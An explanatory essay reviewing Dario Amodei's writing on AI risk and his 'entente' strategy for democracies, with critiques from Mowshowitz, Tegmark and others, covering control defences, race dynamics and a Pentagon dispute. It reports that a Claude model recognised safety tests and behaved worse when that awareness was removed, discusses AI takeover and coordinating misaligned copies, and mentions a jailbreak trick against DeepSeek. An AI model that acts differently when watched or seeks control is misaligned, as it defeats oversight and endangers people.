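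But Amodei expects some strange behaviour to be persistent and destructive. A model might decide, for example, that humans deserve to die because they eat animals, or that it is in a video game and has to defeat every other player. He thinks this is enough to make the danger real, though he says the odds of overcoming it are good.

Mowshowitz said the essay improved his opinion of Anthropic slightly, but he thought it misrepresented people who worry more about AI than Amodei does. Power is useful to an AI whether it has one goal or a hundred. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime proponent of the pessimistic view, as saying that a superintelligence that wants both paperclips and staples would produce the same results as one that wants only paperclips. Writers use a single goal in their examples because it is easier to explain.

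This answers Amodei's point about narrow goals, but not his broader doubt that theory can predict what training will produce. Mowshowitz expects the humanlike quirks to disappear as AI becomes more capable, but that is also a prediction from theory.

Mowshowitz also disliked the term "autonomy risks", which Amodei uses where Mowshowitz would write "AI takeover" or "everyone dies". This is a fair criticism of Amodei's labels, but his argument is blunt enough.

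Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, noticed a change in the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that signs of a dangerous situation might be sudden and hard to spot, and that it should act as though it might be in such a situation until it had enough evidence otherwise. In 2026 Amodei wrote that much more significant action would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, since Anthropic was writing about its own conduct and Amodei mainly about rules for everyone.

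Still, Amodei himself gives a reason not to wait for such evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognize when some of its safety tests were tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it no longer recognized it was being evaluated, it behaved worse. If models behave well only when they detect a test, the evidence may not appear until they are in use.

### Amodei's plan for keeping control

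The first essay did not describe how AI would be kept under control. In the risk essay, Amodei partly fills this gap by listing four defences. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, which sets out the values it should have and the reasons for them. Researchers study the model's internal workings for signs of trouble, a field called interpretability. The company monitors its models in use and publishes the problems it finds. It also wants laws that require other developers to be equally open.

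Amodei thought it feasible to train Claude during 2026 so that it would almost never go against the spirit of its constitution. He was fairly optimistic because the effects of training at the level of character seemed to carry over well to situations the training hadn't covered.

But he granted that nobody could know this for sure. A more capable Claude will meet new situations, where unnoticed flaws in its training could show up. That is why he wants researchers to look inside the model as well as test its behaviour.

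Mowshowitz considers the constitution the best approach currently available, but he doesn't expect it to be enough on its own in the end. He also finds interpretability useful but warns that it could stop working or lead researchers to think they know more than they do. He thinks publishing problems helps but doesn't solve them.

Amodei also does not count on well-behaved AIs to keep the others in check. Developers across the industry use similar training methods, so those methods could fail in many systems at once. Even a few misaligned AIs might do great harm with technologies that favour the attacker. Mowshowitz adds that many of the AIs would be copies of one model and could probably coordinate far better than people do.

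## The plan for democracies to lead in AI

Even if people keep control of powerful AI, somebody has to settle which people. Amodei's answer is the democracies, acting together. Amodei calls his plan an entente strategy, and it has six steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its own supply of AI chips and of the machines that make them.
2. It scales quickly, which means training more capable AI systems as fast as it can.
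3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
4. It uses the resulting lead, which may be only temporary, to gain "robust military superiority".
5. It offers a share of AI's benefits to countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
6. As more countries join, the worst adversaries become isolated, until they do better by giving up the contest and taking the same offer.

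The democracies might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Amodei calls this hopeful outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union broke up and many people in the West expected liberal democracy to spread everywhere. He presents the plan as his current guess and warns that it needs close cooperation between AI companies and governments, as well as very wise decisions about when to threaten and when to reward.

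Amodei wants democracies to lead because AI-powered authoritarianism seems to him "too terrible to contemplate". He explained why more fully in his 2026 essay on risks. Dictators today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei imagines AI doing this work instead, by reading all of a country's communications, listing everyone who disagrees with the government, and directing armed drones that follow citizens around. A country with powerful AI could also attack countries without it, which he likens to a war between humans and mice. He isn't sure that nuclear weapons would deter such an attack, because AI might find the submarines that carry them or disable the satellites that detect launches.

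In a footnote, Amodei says that "entente" is the title of a forthcoming paper that lays out roughly the same strategy, from RAND, an American research organization that advises the government on defence. RAND doesn't seem to have published a paper under that title. In the closest match, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) urged the United States to work with its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in the most advanced AI. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, was one of the four authors. But RAND has also published warnings about racing. For example, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) think an all-out race would pose serious national security risks for the United States itself.

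### Tegmark's suicide race

Tegmark's reply of October 2024 is the best-known attack on the strategy. He writes about AGI, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. This is close to what Amodei calls powerful AI. Tegmark argues that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. If the West races to build it, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety to get there first. Whoever finishes first will then lose control of the AGI, with disastrous results for everyone. Tegmark calls this a suicide race because, unlike in an arms race, finishing first leaves no one better off.

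The argument depends mostly on its first step, that alignment is unsolved. One commenter agreed with most of the essay but thought that decent plans for aligning AGI existed, so the race wasn't clearly suicidal. The hope of controlling AGI would then keep many people racing, whether or not that hope was justified.

Another commenter asked whether China would hold back if the West did. There is some evidence that Beijing's ambitions don't depend on Western hostility. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, notes that China began its big state chipmaking programmes years before America restricted chip sales. But a country can want its own chips for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about whether its leaders would race to build something they thought they couldn't control.

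### Tool AI

Tegmark's alternative is tool AI, which he defines as controllable AI that helps people reach specific goals. He thinks it could deliver almost everything people want from AI, including new medicines, safer roads and cleaner energy. Each country would adopt safety standards for AI, as it already does for drugs and aircraft, with light rules for harmless products and strict rules for dangerous ones. Companies would have to show that a system met the standards before selling it.

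AGI would fail the safety standards Tegmark proposes, because nobody can yet show that it is controllable. Regulators require jet engines to have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour, and he thinks AGI developers should have to give a similar numerical guarantee. The standards would cover the development of AGI as well as its sale. They would give companies a strong reason to solve the control problem, since companies could make a fortune once they did. He thinks a wait of a couple of decades would be worth it.

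He argues that the American government and the Chinese Communist Party would each ban uncontrollable AI at home without first needing a treaty, because neither wants a company in its own country to build something that overthrows it. Only then would the two governments have a reason to harmonize their rules and press other countries to follow.

The comments under Tegmark's essay contain several good objections:

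- *The definition assumes the answer.* If tool AI is whatever people can control, then "build tool AI" just means "build AI safely". Tegmark replied that the burden of proof would lie with the companies. That is a real policy, but it doesn't tell anybody how to build a safe assistant.
- *Tools can help build what the rules forbid.* A perfectly obedient assistant could write the code for an uncontrollable AI if someone asked it to. Tegmark agreed that the rules would have to ban unrestricted assistants and allow only more limited ones.
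- *Tool AI may not be competitive.* One commenter asked where o1-preview, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, would fit. Nobody could give a confident numerical guarantee for it, so the West might have to abandon that whole line of development.
- *The ban would get harder to enforce.* As hardware and methods improve, the computing power needed for AGI could shrink from a giant datacentre to a home computer. Governments would end up inspecting one another's secret facilities and confiscating people's machines.
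- *Governments could cheat.* A country could enforce strict standards for consumer products while its army built AGI in secret.

The objection about competitiveness has grown stronger since 2024. Companies now sell AI agents that work alone for hours, and requiring aircraft-like guarantees would probably take most of these agents off the market. Tegmark might accept that, but it would restrict AI much more than he implies with "full steam ahead with tool AI".

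### How a rival would see the plan

Tegmark's argument depends on AGI being uncontrollable, but another objection applies even if AGI can be controlled. Haydn Belfield, who works on AI governance, and Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, asked how a rival would respond to an announced plan to keep it permanently weaker. A government that expects to face an unbeatable opponent in five years has a strong reason to act before then. It could race harder, steal the leading models, or sabotage the datacentres and chip factories that the plan depends on.

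In what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, steps that one country takes to defend itself look like aggression to another, which responds in kind. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a 2026 article in Current Affairs, criticizes Amodei for never discussing this problem. The article adds that readers who know some history might shudder at the word "entente", the name for the alliance of Britain, France and Russia that went to war with Germany in 1914.

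Amodei's plan allows rivals to join the coalition, but the conditions have become stricter. In his June 2026 essay on policy, he says that members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. The Chinese Communist Party would probably see that as giving up its hold on power, so the offer is unlikely to reassure China, the rival it most needs to reassure. Amodei also says that each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, which may attract countries between the democracies and their rivals.

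### When holding back is better

A simple model with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that losing control of AI costs 100 and that a rival's dominance costs 50. Let p be the chance that powerful AI escapes control once somebody builds it, and r the chance that the rival builds it even if the democracies hold back. If the democracies race, suppose the rival still has a 20% chance of winning. The expected costs are:

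Racing: 100p + 10(1 − p)

Holding back: r × (100p + 50(1 − p))

If p is 0.2, racing costs 28 and holding back costs 60r. Holding back is then better only if r is below about 0.47. But racing may itself make AI more dangerous, because racers skip safety work. If it raises p to 0.4, while a rival building alone still faces 0.2, racing costs 46 and holding back is better whenever r is below about 0.77. Other values of p give these results:

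| p if the rival builds alone | p in a race | Holding back is better if r is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | below 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | below 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | below 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | anything at all |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | below 0.96 |

So the dispute depends on whether the rival would also show restraint and how much racing adds to the danger. A commenter made nearly the same point to Tegmark, saying the essay made no progress on the key questions of how likely AGI is to take over and how likely China is to pursue it if America doesn't.

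A commenter named Akash pressed Tegmark on r by asking whether he would support an entente if there were compelling evidence that China's leaders wanted AGI as quickly as possible and would not cooperate. Tegmark answered that each country would refrain out of self-interest, with or without an agreement, which rejects the question's premise. He also said that building AGI without a convincing plan for control would be crazy even for someone who feared dictatorship far more than extinction. The model doesn't fully support this. If p is 0.9 and the rival is certain to go ahead, the expected loss is 91 from racing and 95 from holding back, because racing leaves some chance of a good result. His claim requires either some chance that the rival will hold back or some extra danger from racing. Both seem plausible, but he has to argue for them.

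Amodei has the opposite difficulty. He is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but thinks countries might agree to limit its use for biological weapons, since even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks. They presumably don't want to lose control to a machine either. In the LessWrong discussion of his 2026 essay, a commenter asked how anyone knows that rivals would refuse a slowdown if a group of countries bargained for it seriously, and suggested that inspectors could probably detect the training of powerful AI because it takes so many resources. Amodei may be right that r is high, but nobody has tested this.

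RAND has described the choice facing America and China as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced. The model above gives more reason for hope because it includes no prize for winning. If the rival is certain to hold back, a country loses nothing by holding back too, and racing only adds danger, so restraint can last as long as each side trusts the other. If racing raises p far enough, it is a mistake whatever the rival does, and the main task is to convince each country's leaders of that.

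The threshold also depends on the 50 assigned to a rival's dominance. One commenter guessed that Amodei thinks permanent authoritarianism is much more likely than extinction if nobody acts to prevent it, while people who worry most about AI think the reverse. Another pointed out that the two groups might agree on how likely dictatorship is if people keep control of AI, and disagree only on whether they will keep it. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is as bad as losing control would replace the 50 with 100, and at a p of 0.2 would hold back only if r were below 0.36. Frelinger and Mueller propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that coming second is less of a disaster. If that lowered the 50 to 20, the threshold would rise to about 0.64.

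### Room to be careful

The model doesn't distinguish a close race from one with a comfortable lead, though the two may differ a great deal. Anthropic agrees with Tegmark that a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety checks and make governments reluctant to regulate. But it draws the opposite conclusion, that democracies should deny China chips until they are 12 to 24 months ahead. With that lead, democracies would have time to be careful and more influence in safety talks with Beijing.

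This is the best argument for the entente strategy, but it works only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety. American companies also race against one another, so a lead over China doesn't give any of them time to spare. "Scaling quickly" also uses up the time a lead is supposed to provide. Amodei's September 2026 call for slower progress fits this argument better than his 2024 essay does.

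Anthropic also argues that it matters who builds AI first, because Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In American government tests that used a common trick to get round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence about misuse but much weaker evidence about loss of control, since a model that refuses bad requests might still pursue bad goals of its own.

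### Whether AI favours democracy

Amodei hopes that the strategy would also change countries from within. He sees no reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, but thinks it might if democracies control the best systems. He expects better health and education to weaken support for authoritarian leaders. He also expects free information to undermine dictators, who survive partly by keeping people from realizing how many others share their discontent. Democracies could offer AI services that autocracies can't block. Amodei imagines these giving everyone a superhuman AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped to bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and has written about how to break a dictator's hold on people.

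T. Greer and Mowshowitz both doubted that truth and free information favour democracy in this way. Amodei himself gives some grounds for doubt, noting that people expected the internet to spread democracy but it may have helped autocrats instead, and that American policymakers wrongly expected trade to liberalize China. In 2026 he went further and wrote that AI could essentially brainwash many or most people into any ideology. If so, the side with the more persuasive AI wins the argument, whether or not it is telling the truth. An AI Popović in everyone's pocket would also be at least as useful to people trying to overthrow an elected government as to dissidents under a dictatorship.

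Announcing this part of the plan also makes the security dilemma worse. A service that is designed to help citizens bring down their rulers, and that the rulers can't switch off, is about as clear a threat as one government can make to another.

Amodei ends the essay with Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*. A man from the Culture, a free and generous society, visits a brutal empire that chooses its leaders through a complex game, and beats the emperor at it. Amodei takes this to show that the Culture's values are a winning strategy. But the Culture in the novel is far more advanced than the empire, superintelligent machines largely run it, and its agents manipulate the player into going because they want the empire to fall. The story is at least as good an illustration of what overwhelming technological superiority can do. Amodei plainly thinks the coalition of democracies needs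 military superiority, which it wouldn't need if decent values won by themselves.

### Chips and copying in 2026

Amodei has kept the plan and made it more specific. In January 2026 he wrote that refusing to sell chips and chipmaking tools to China was perhaps the most important single action available. In June he added mutual defence, including shared intelligence and joint production of drones. He also proposed steadily increasing both the benefits of joining the democratic coalition and the disadvantages of staying out. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026) likens his approach to Cold War strategy.

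Chip controls have left China with far less computing power. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce only 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that tighter restrictions would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

The gap between the models is much smaller. In May, Anthropic put it at several months or more. Amodei has compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. A lead of several months is far shorter than that, and even the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants may not give democracies the superiority his plan requires.

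Anthropic blames smuggled chips, datacentres that Chinese companies rent abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic sells the models being copied, so it has an interest in this explanation, but it also cites Chinese sources. An article in a state-owned outlet called distillation the "back door" on which Chinese laboratories depend, and a former ByteDance researcher said they use it to avoid investing in their own data. If copying matters that much, the entente strategy has a weakness, because the coalition is supposed to win support by sharing AI widely and every new user is another possible route for copying it.

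### Abuse by democracies and the Pentagon dispute

The largest change in Amodei's position since 2024 concerns the threat from democracies themselves. A commenter on Tegmark's essay had asked who would control the AI that won the race, and argued that if it was the president, America would remain a democracy only as long as the president wished. The 2024 essay barely addressed this. In 2026 Amodei ranked democracies as the second most serious threat, behind the Chinese Communist Party, and AI companies as the fourth. He compared armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

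Amodei's new rule is that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He calls mass surveillance and mass propaganda aimed at a country's own citizens entirely illegitimate. He is less strict about fully autonomous weapons, because they may help defend countries such as Ukraine. His main fear about these weapons is that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

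A dispute with the Pentagon soon tested the rule. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which had a $200 million contract with Anthropic, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In a public statement that February, Amodei refused to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

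The Pentagon had a serious argument. Voters elect governments to make military decisions, and nobody elected Amodei, who writes that AI companies lack the legitimacy of a state. But "any lawful purpose" allows a great deal when the law is out of date. For example, American agencies can legally buy personal data from private companies, and AI makes it possible to analyse everyone's data at once.

The dispute exposes a gap in the entente strategy, which calls for companies and governments to cooperate closely but doesn't say what happens when they disagree about the limits. A company can't enforce Amodei's rule if it gives way, but if it refuses, a more compliant competitor may take its place in the coalition's defence. In June Amodei proposed putting the limits into law. Congress would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stop agencies from buying data in bulk,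 and a court or legal panel might hold an off switch for the weapons. People facing government action would have a right to AI advice as good as the government's own. These laws would take the decision away from both the company and the president, but Congress would have to pass them, and a president who wanted the powers could veto them.
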